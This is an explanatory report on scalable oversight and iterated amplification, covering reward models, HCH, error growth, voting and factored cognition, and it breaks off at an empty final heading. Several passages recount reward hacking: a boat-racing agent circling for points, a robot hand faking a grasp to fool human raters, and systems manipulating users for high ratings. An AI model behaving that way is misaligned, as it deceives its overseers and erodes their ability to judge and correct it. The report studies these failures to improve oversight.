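# Scalable oversight through amplification: summaries, checkable insights and sub-questions as aids to human judgement

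## What problem is amplification meant to solve?

Amplification is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. The person works with copies of an AI model, which summarise material, point out facts the person can check, or answer smaller questions that bear on the large one. If the group judges better than the model does by itself, developers can train the next version of the model on the group's judgements, and that version can then help with harder questions. The computer scientist Paul Christiano developed the idea in the 2010s, partly while at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models reliably when people cannot easily judge their work.

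### Where training signals come from

Training a model requires a training signal, which is information about which of its outputs are better. The signal can be a label ("this photograph shows a cat"), a score, or a comparison between two outputs. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, points out that machine-learning theory usually takes this signal as given, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

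Developers can use a training signal in two main ways. In supervised learning, they show the model examples with the right answers and adjust it until its outputs match. In reinforcement learning, the model acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that received high reward more likely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives an example for each combination of learning method and signal source.

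| | An algorithm supplies the signal | A person supplies the signal | "Beyond human scale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A short program can count the score in a game of Go, and a passenger can judge whether a car drives well, though no program can. Some tasks are too hard for either a program or a person to judge directly. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) gives economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network as examples, and reports no known general method for getting a useful signal on such tasks. Feedback does arrive eventually, such as whether an economy grew, but it takes years, which is far too slow to learn from.

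Christiano and colleagues count a task as beyond "human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor take in enough information to judge someone else's performance. Designing a transit system is such a task, although firms of planners do it. The hope behind amplification is that one person with many copies of a model might do what a firm can, and eventually more.

### Training on human ratings

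When people supply the training signal, the first problem is cost, because reinforcement learning may need far more judgements than anyone could pay for. Developers usually address this by having people rate or compare a modest number of outputs, then training a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use its predictions to train the main model. This has become a standard way to make chatbots helpful.

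The reward model predicts what raters approve of, including their mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offer some evidence that these mistakes don't largely cancel out over many ratings, as random ones would. They asked 475 people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. Each person could search the web but had no AI help. On average, they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. Using the majority verdict of five or six raters on each sentence raised this only to 80.6%. If every rater had an independent 75% chance of being right on every sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time, so the errors seem to have clustered on the same sentences. More raters of the same kind would not fix that, and a reward model could learn the shared errors as if they were preferences.

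The raters were not trained fact-checkers, and specialists might have done better. But they judged only one sentence at a time and could check it with a search engine, which is much easier than judging a transit plan.

### How a stand-in for the goal goes wrong

When developers cannot measure what they want, they measure a proxy, something that usually goes along with it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well rise and fall together in everyday data. But training selects for whatever scores highest, and some of the highest scores come from behaviour that does not serve the goal. A system that maximises reported satisfaction may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

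*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, many of this type. One concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers rewarded an agent for its score, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire repeatedly and crashed into other boats, it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average, without needing to finish the race.

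Anyone watching that boat could see that something was wrong, which suggests basing the reward on human judgment. A team that included Christiano tried this in 2017, in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues also recount. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, which in one task was for a robot hand to grasp an object. Their approval turned out to be another proxy for the goal. They saw the scene from a single camera, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

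The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate. They kept the same goal but improved what the overseer, the person whose judgement supplies the training signal, could see. They could do this because they knew what a real grasp looks like and had noticed the fake one. A model that drafts transit plans might learn to write proposals that officials like, with optimistic passenger forecasts and the awkward costs in an appendix, and there may be no comparable way for anyone to notice.

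### Three kinds of help with one question

Christiano and colleagues use the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. They describe two conventional ways to train a model to do this. Developers could train it to imitate human judgements, but these may be far from the best available. Or they could train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

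Suppose design A is a rail line and design B is a network of express buses. The overseer is a city official who has a week to review a file of several thousand pages.

A model could write a **summary** of the main considerations on each side, so that the official can weigh points in the file they would not otherwise have read. The official has to trust the model's selection, since a summary that omits the best objection to the rail line reads as smoothly as one that includes it. But people can train a model to summarise well by using texts short enough for them to read. In a talk, Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, made this point about the question of whether to have laser eye surgery. Someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether "yes" or "no" is the better answer when each comes with a plausible reason. But if they ask which factors the ten most relevant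 Reddit posts discuss, they can read the posts and see which answer is better.

A **checkable insight** is hard to find but easy to verify. Suppose the model points out that the rail line's passenger forecast relies on a connecting bus route that the same plan abolishes 900 pages later. The official might need days to find this contradiction but, given the page numbers, can confirm it in two minutes without having to trust the model. Stuhlmüller's team used quotations in a similar way. In one of their exercises, people who had not read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, had to decide whether the plan could have worked. They could not judge that outright, but they could judge which of two quotations from the article better supported a narrow claim about a small test boat. Each such insight settles only one point, so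 the official still doesn't know how many other contradictions the file contains.

**Sub-questions** divide the judgement itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking how useful each design is, what it would cost in total, and what risks it carries. Each of these questions can be divided further. Copies of the model answer them, and the official combines the answers. Combining them requires value judgements, such as how many months of torn-up streets a shorter commute is worth. The researchers hope the model will learn such judgements from how people combine the answers. They require only that the answers help *at all*, not that the division be efficient.

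It is disputed whether even that bar can be met for the hardest questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which considers research tasks without clear criteria of success, argues that the smaller questions still call for judgement and that existing methods cannot combine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another. Both objections apply to the transit case. If the city grows more slowly than planners expect, the forecasts of passengers, fares and crowding will all be wrong together, and an official who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

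### Which questions people can supervise

A person can supervise some questions directly. For example, the official can look at the map to check whether design B puts a stop within five minutes' walk of the hospital. OpenAI's example from network security is whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

For other questions, a person can supervise a model's answers with help. The official cannot estimate the cost of a rail line from scratch, but can judge an estimate once a model has found comparable projects and explained how this one differs. We can usually check later whether this kind of help worked, by comparing the person's judgement with an expert's answer or the actual cost.

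There are also questions that no one can answer directly, such as which design would leave the city better off overall in thirty years. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the example of a person trying to judge the quality of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The plan defines good supervision in such a case as providing a signal as good as one from an overseer who understood all the reasons behind the system's output and could reflect on the decision without limit.

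No such overseer exists, so nobody can measure directly how close a method comes to the standard. Researchers mostly experiment on questions whose answers they know but keep from the overseer, as Stuhlmüller's team did with the article. Success on these questions is good evidence about questions that people can supervise with help. To extend this result to questions that no one can answer, researchers must also argue that each hard question reduces to ones people can supervise. The DeepMind plan calls that a hypothesis, and adds that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions.

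### Help with a decision and help with training

The official in the example could use all this help to make one decision, and many people already use AI systems this way. When amplification is used as a training method, the official's verdict becomes training data, and the next model learns to produce such verdicts itself.

In Christiano and colleagues' design, questions are divided into sub-questions only to generate this data. The trained model answers in one step, and may reach its answer in a completely different way from the person. OpenAI notes that some other learning algorithms break a problem down each time someone poses it. Training once takes less computation when many people will ask, but someone who later asks about a transit plan gets the conclusion without the sub-answers that could have exposed a mistake.

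Errors also matter more in training than in advice, so help that is good enough for advice may be too unreliable for training. An official misled by a slanted summary makes one bad decision about one city. If the same slant misleads overseers across thousands of training examples, the next model learns it, and reinforcement learning will favour whatever exploits it, much as it favoured the robot hand in front of the camera.

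### Where the idea and its names came from

The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues. In the problem it describes, people can judge an AI's work well but don't have time to inspect it thoroughly in every case. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The real test of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, with an occasional thorough inspection to show when those signals mislead.

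Later writers focused on the limits of the overseer's ability rather than the overseer's time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the 2016 definition alongside a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper also finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

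Christiano came to amplification through a series of blog posts. An early one proposed "approval-directed" agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares this to a person seeing an action and rating it from 1 to 5. An agent could earn high ratings by merely seeming helpful, so Christiano proposed also training it to explain its actions and having the overseer examine the explanations closely. The overseer has to be able to follow these explanations, and amplification makes that possible by providing trusted AI assistants. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano still favoured simply asking people "Is this good?" and working to help them answer better.

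Google DeepMind calls the same line of work "amplified oversight". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, explain that "scalable" could suggest covering many situations, as a monitoring system must, whereas they mean the quality of supervision in any single situation. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say the aim is to let weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Their team now puts most of its effort on amplified oversight into debate, a related method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

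## How does a model learn to answer questions its teacher cannot?

In each round of iterated amplification, a person answers questions with the current model's help. The model then trains on those answers so that it can help with harder questions in the next round.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H poses a sub-question Q₁ and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. This repeats until H has posed a fixed number k of sub-questions. H then reads the sub-answers and decides on a final answer A. The transcript of this process is (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

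X could train directly on H's answers, but it needs far more of them than a person has time to give. The researchers therefore train a second model, H', to imitate what H does in the transcripts. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H' trains on the transcripts, learning to predict which sub-questions H asks and how H turns the sub-answers into an answer.
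3. H' takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with X's help. Here the system keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs by supervised learning, so that it goes from Q to A in one step.

In the fourth process, distillation, X learns to reproduce alone what the group produced together. H' has an easier job than X because it only splits questions and combines replies, so the researchers expected it to need much less data.

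At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. Once X is reliable on easy questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those in turn. X's training target therefore keeps changing as X improves. H' has to keep training too, because the sub-answers it must respond to also change. To steady the process, the researchers gave H' sub-answers from an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

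### A case worked by hand

One task in the 2018 experiments involves permutations. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items sent to the same item. For example, a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 5 might send 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5, and 5 back to 1. The expression σ⁴(1) means the number you reach by starting at 1 and applying σ four times.

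Suppose H can look up one application of the rule but cannot follow a long chain. In the first round, H looks up σ(1) = 3 and then σ(3) = 4, and concludes that σ²(1) = 4. After enough such examples, X can take two steps at once from any starting point.

In the second round H wants σ⁴(1). H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 4, then asks X for σ²(4) and gets 5. So σ⁴(1) = 5, and tracing the chain 1→3→4→2→5 by hand confirms it. In both rounds H asks for half the steps, then asks again starting from the reply. Four more rounds reach σ⁶⁴.

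| Round | Question | First reply | Second reply, which is the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ²(1) | σ(1) = 3 | σ(3) = 4 |
| 2 | σ⁴(1) | σ²(1) = 4 | σ²(4) = 5 |
| 3 | σ⁸(1) | σ⁴(1) = 5 | σ⁴(5) = 2 |
| 4 | σ¹⁶(1) | σ⁸(1) = 2 | σ⁸(2) = 3 |
| 5 | σ³²(1) | σ¹⁶(1) = 3 | σ¹⁶(3) = 4 |
| 6 | σ⁶⁴(1) | σ³²(1) = 4 | σ³²(4) = 5 |

The rule returns to its starting point every five steps, so 64 steps are twelve full cycles plus four steps. The answer should therefore equal σ⁴(1), and it does.

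Without the training between rounds, the trick would save nothing. The question about σ⁶⁴ would become two questions about σ³², then four about σ¹⁶, and finally 64 separate look-ups. Because X has already learned to answer σ³² in one step, H needs only two replies. (Odd powers take one extra look-up at the end.)

In the actual experiment, the permutations had up to 64 items and the powers went up to 63. The researchers drew the permutations at random, so X could not rely on memorised answers and had to learn a procedure that works on any permutation. X read the whole permutation, while H and H' saw only questions and replies. That would matter for something like a thousand-page planning file, which a person could perhaps ask good questions about without reading all of it.

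### What the five experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing problems. For each one they wrote a short program to play the part of H.

| Task | Example of a question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is x, if x is defined as f(y, z)? | Find y, find z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does σ⁴⁰ send item 7? | Ask for half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
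| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings matching `0**1**`? | Put 0 for the first star, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first stop, ask how far t is from there, add one | 24,000 |

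For comparison, the same kind of model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification needed no correct answers to whole questions and learned all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown. A labelled example gives the solution to an entire problem, while a call to the program only shows how to split a question and combine the replies, so the two counts measure different things. But they are the right counts to compare if a person has to supply the data, because someone might manage ten thousand demonstrations of how to split a question, but nobody will solve ten million hard problems.

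Saving human effort this way requires more computation. Generating each answer that X trains on takes between three and ten calls to both X and H'. Since X trains on each question-answer pair about ten times, generating the data takes about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubles the total per question.

Unlike the other tasks, the shortest-path task uses a sub-question that is no easier than the original. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the program asks X that same question. It then compares the answer with a second candidate, which may be a random neighbour of x, and keeps the one that seems closer to y. X still improves, because choosing the better of two guesses works better than making one. So amplification doesn't strictly need easier sub-questions, as long as the group of copies does better than a single copy.

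A hand-written program stood in for H, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real questions, or whether a model could learn their untidy way of doing it. The program also follows its rule every time, but a person would sometimes choose a useless sub-question or misread a reply, and H' would learn from those transcripts too.

Choosing practice questions was also easier than it would be elsewhere. X can only help with sub-questions similar to those it has trained on, and the researchers picked their questions so that every sub-question would also come up reasonably often. Someone training a model on transit plans, by contrast, would have to foresee that a question about a rail line leads to one about interest rates.

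OpenAI said the work was at a very early stage and planned to bring in people later. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed high-school mathematics as a next step, to test whether learning to split problems could beat ordinary supervised learning. It also proposed a project that trains networks on the internal workings of computer programs.

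### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The loop closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Christiano explains the parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The program has a network that suggests moves, but before it plays, it runs 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations, guided by that network. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's result, which makes the next search stronger. The search corresponds to amplification, and training the network to predict its result corresponds to distillation.

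But Go has rules that determine who won, and AlphaGo Zero also trains its network to predict the winner. If the search develops a bad habit, the program loses games and the habit shows up in the data. Iterated amplification has no such outside check. The way H combines sub-answers is the only definition of a good answer, which Christiano and colleagues describe as an implicit objective. They present this as the main novelty of their experiments, which showed that the loop can be stable without an outside score. However, if H consistently gives too little weight to construction costs, X will learn to judge transit plans the same way, and no outside result will reveal the error.

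### The imagined limit

If the loop ran forever and every round of training worked perfectly, X would become what Christiano calls HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had such a machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end.

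Nobody could build this infinite group, but it is meant to define precisely what the training aims for. Christiano proposed it as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it has plenty of problems. In a finite version, if Hugh asks three sub-questions, each copy asks three more, and this continues for five levels below Hugh, the group has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 members. Two further levels bring it to 3,280. A model trained by iterated amplification is supposed to approximate the answer of such a group while doing the work of one reader.

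In the comments on the HCH post, a reader called cousin_it pointed out a gap in the definition. The machine's answers must equal the answers Hugh gives when he uses the machine, but many sets of answers may meet that requirement, some of them strange. If Hugh just repeats the machine's answer, for example, any answer satisfies the definition. Cutting the tree off at some depth removes the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom have no machine and must answer for themselves. Actual training also works from the bottom up, from easy questions to hard ones, although the shortest-path program shows that a sub-question can repeat the original.

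HCH also leaves open whether 364 people who each think briefly can match one person who thinks for a long time, and whether a trained model would keep to the group's intentions. Even if both were true, mistakes by its members would still be an obstacle for a real version.

### How errors grow

The tree with three sub-questions per question and five levels has 3⁵ = 243 questions in its bottom row, called leaves, which members answer directly. If each member answers a leaf correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 243 answers are right is 0.99²⁴³, or about 9%. With a sixth level there would be 729 leaves, and the chance would fall below 0.1%.

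This count is generous because it assumes that nobody makes a mistake when combining the replies. The tree has 121 members who combine replies, and if they too are right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless result is under 3%. For a 90% chance that all the leaves are right, members could make no more than one error in about 2,300 answers.

But a wrong leaf doesn't always spoil the result. If the official choosing between a rail line and express buses gets one maintenance estimate wrong, they will probably still choose the better design. The arithmetic applies in full to tasks like the permutation, where one wrong step makes every later step wrong.

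Errors still compound when X is trained in rounds. An answer about σ⁴ depends on two answers about σ², and one about σ⁸ on two about σ⁴. Suppose that in each round X fails to learn the right answer 1% of the time, on top of any errors in the replies it learned from. If the errors are independent and X copies every error in those replies, its accuracy on σ⁶⁴ will be 0.99⁶³, or about 53%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this. At each level, the group needed several correct replies from X at once, so it was slightly less accurate than X was on the level below. X was in turn less accurate than the group it imitated.

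Their models nevertheless learned the tasks. This may be partly because distillation can remove errors as well as add them. If most examples follow a rule and the mistakes are scattered, a model can learn the rule and ignore the mistakes, but it cannot do this when the mistakes follow their own rule.

### What a vote can repair

The obvious remedy is to ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano applies this to a copy that behaves badly by chance, say on one day in a million. A large group would very rarely have two copies behaving badly on the same day, so the others could outvote the bad one.

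When three copies answer a yes-or-no leaf, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, that happens about 3 times in 10,000. Using three copies for every leaf then raises the chance that the whole bottom row is correct from 9% to 93%, but triples the work.

If all three copies instead miss the same 1% of questions, the vote does not lower the error rate. The human raters of Gemini's answers had a similar problem, as they tended to misjudge the same sentences. In practice, the copies presumably share some of their errors but not all.

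| How members answer each leaf | Accuracy per leaf | Chance that all 243 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 99% | 9% |
| Three copies, independent errors | 99.97% | 93% |
| Three copies, half of the errors shared | 99.49% | 29% |
| Three copies, all errors shared | 99% | 9% |

In the third row, adding more voters hardly helps. A thousand copies would raise the figure from 29% to about 30%, because only the shared errors would remain.

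### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier experiments, language models that tried to write out long solutions on their own went wrong within a few hundred moves.

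The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the state of the pegs, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. It had to return the next move and the resulting state, which went to the next call. No call had to track the long history that causes errors when one model works alone.

For every move the system collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree on one alternative (the worst case), then the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

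pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing the whole task without a mistake is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in a thousand for short replies. At that rate, a system without voting would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole task. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of making none. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need just a few more votes per move.

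The full run finished without an error. The small steps also helped with voting, since votes only count together if they match exactly. Ten copies asked for one move will mostly agree, but if asked for fifty moves, they might give ten different lists. The researchers calculated that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and a trial suggested this was roughly true. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Many of these failures came from replies that were very long or badly formatted, a sign that the model had become confused early on. The system discarded such replies and asked again, which removed some of the shared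 errors.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the two wrong replies the researchers published, the model read one list backwards, took disk 14 for the top disk when it was disk 2, and chose the same illegal move. But the replies wrote down the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates, which split the wrong vote. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing in extra samples drawn afterwards. Still, a shared misreading had come much closer to winning than an error rate of one in a thousand would suggest.

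This is an impressive test of voting, but it covers only one part of amplification, since no model trained on the results and no person took part. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model had to follow instructions but not work out the steps. In a smaller experiment, they let the model split the problem itself, with votes on how to split it and how to combine the results. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right once enough copies voted. Votes are easy to count in arithmetic because each problem has exactly one right answer. Two good answers to "what are the main risks of this plan?" will rarely match word for word, so a further judge, probably another model, would have to decide whether they agree.

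### When the copies share a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues state that for voting to work, the right answer must be likely to turn up and no wrong answer can be more likely. This condition nearly always holds for a single move of a puzzle when the rule is in view, but it often fails on harder questions.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from each of two small language models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, a majority vote lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the chance rose a great deal on a minority of questions. Adding samples makes the model's most common answer more likely to win the vote, which lowers the chance of a correct result when that answer is wrong.

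Both models were weak on this material. Better models' most common answers are wrong on fewer questions, and voting has worked very well on easier material. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems. But better models' mistakes may also be more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with and without a mode in which they reason at length before answering. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. The models were also wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

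Perhaps different models would make different mistakes. They do to some extent, but less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both fail is

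p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term of the formula is the overlap that chance would produce. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written verdicts. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong 1% of the time would fail together on 0.26% of questions, 26 times the 0.01% expected by chance. They also compared pairs from the same family of models with pairs from different families, using verdicts read from the models' internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation but made little difference to how often both models accepted a falsehood.

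Correlation also limits what a large panel can add. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average vote of N equally accurate models as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where p is now the chance of being right and ρ is the correlation between votes. As N grows, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero. At a correlation of 0.25, the average vote of a panel of any size therefore varies at least as much as that of four independent voters.

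*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of that gap must come from giving weaker models an equal vote. But when models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the knowledge was nearly always present among the models, but the majority vote did not always select it.

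In iterated amplification, the voters are copies of a single model, so voting is unlikely to correct the errors they share. If X has wrongly learned that passenger forecasts for new rail lines are usually accurate, its copies will agree, the error will pass up the tree, and the next version of X will train on the conclusion. The 2018 experiments were protected against this because every chain of sub-questions ended in a look-up that always returned the correct fact. On a real question, many chains would end in someone's judgement, which could be wrong.

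## Which hard questions can be broken into easier ones?

Iterated amplification worked on permutations because the researchers had a rule for splitting every question, but nobody has such a rule for choosing between two transit plans. Outside puzzles, the method therefore relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people or models can do hard thinking in many small, mostly independent pieces.

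Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see the answer at once. If each copy can call on 100 more, the group has 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours of thinking time, which is more than most people work in a year. A bright student could learn a good deal of physics in that time, but no member of the group gets more than 15 minutes. Ought's examples of questions too hard to answer in 15 minutes include what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. The hypothesis implies that the group could still answer many such questions.

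### What a useful sub-question needs

Ought collected estimation questions, including how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. You can answer this by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. This works well because each volume is easier to find than the number of cells, the two volumes together settle the question, and someone could look up the volume of a cell without knowing that the question was about a frog. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call this kind of task "self-contained". A person could solve a self-contained part of a physics problem, for instance, without having seen the whole problem.

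Sub-questions about a transit plan can easily fall short. Answering "What could go wrong with the rail line?" is hardly easier than judging the whole design. "Is there a bus stop within 300 metres of the library?" is easy and self-contained, but the answer barely helps decide which design is better. The answer to "Is the passenger forecast on page 212 reasonable?" would be very informative, but someone may have to read most of the file to find it.

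The answer to a sub-question also has to be short enough to use. An engineer might need a month to discover that a tunnel would flood, but the official only needs to know that it would. If the official had to follow all of the engineer's work, splitting off the question would not have saved the official any time.

Sub-questions don't have to be easy, however. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of judging how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), which experts may well disagree about. According to the paper, splitting still helps if people judge each piece more accurately than they would judge the whole, but nobody knows how often this holds in alignment research. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls it an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

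### The transit tree

The most detailed real-world example from Christiano and colleagues is a tree of sub-questions for comparing two transit designs. The table below paraphrases the 17 questions at the bottom of the tree. The labels in the last column are this report's interpretation, because the researchers did not label the questions. "Fact" includes forecasts.

| Branch | Question | Fact or value? |
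|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: particular needs | Which routes or groups would each design serve well or badly? | Fact |
| | What matters most to each group, and does the design provide it? | Both |
| Usefulness: capacity and demand | How many people travel now, and what is the trend? | Fact |
| | How many could each design carry at the bottlenecks? | Fact |
| Usefulness: performance | How often would services fail or run late? | Fact |
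| | What would the average speeds and waiting times be? | Fact |
| | What would the last mile of a journey cost? | Fact |
| Cost: non-financial | What are the most important effects on the landscape and the use of space? | Both |
| | How costly is the disruption from building and repairs? | Both |
| | What are the social consequences? | Both |
| Cost: construction | What did comparable projects cost? | Fact |
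| | How does this project differ, and how does that change its cost? | Fact |
| Cost: maintenance | What would each kind of maintenance cost? | Fact |
| | What can comparable projects tell us? | Fact |
| Cost: now or later | Could the city borrow the money, and at what interest rate? | Fact |
| | What would the money earn if the city used it elsewhere? | Fact |
| | How much do we prefer benefits now to benefits later? | Value |

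Only one of the 17 questions is purely about values, but it could decide the outcome. Suppose the rail line costs $2 billion more to build than the buses and then saves $100 million a year for 30 years. If the official discounts future savings at 2% a year, they are worth about $2.24 billion today and the rail line wins. At 5%, they are worth $1.54 billion and the buses win, even though the factual answers are the same.

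The official also makes value judgements nearly every time they combine answers, so a model cannot learn those judgements from the sub-questions at the bottom of the tree alone.

The researchers did not further divide the tree's third main branch, a search for risks and other problems. This branch may be the hardest to split, because dividing "what could go wrong?" into parts requires knowing what kinds of things go wrong, and the most serious risk may be one that nobody thought of.

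### Programming in ten-minute turns

The transit tree in the 2018 paper was only an illustration. From September to November of that year, Goldhaber, with help from Ought's team, led an experiment on whether people could solve problems in short turns. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a player who had seen none of the earlier work took over.

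The relay's 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or 288 turns. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, within the 20 to 90 minutes that one of these players would have needed alone. But the turns were unevenly spread, and 15 of the problems got no more than five players each. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that the relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might have improved with practice.

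One player later described opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a clear next step. On one problem, the next step in the notes was a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

The longest chain involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it probably failed because of one faulty line of code. A player often has to understand both the problem and the program to find such a bug, and ten minutes was too short for that. It is hard to turn "find the mistake" into a self-contained task when the mistake could be anywhere.

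The relay tested only one form of factored cognition. Players worked one after another and could see the whole problem, while in amplification each copy receives a separate question. Goldhaber also said afterwards that the poor results might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

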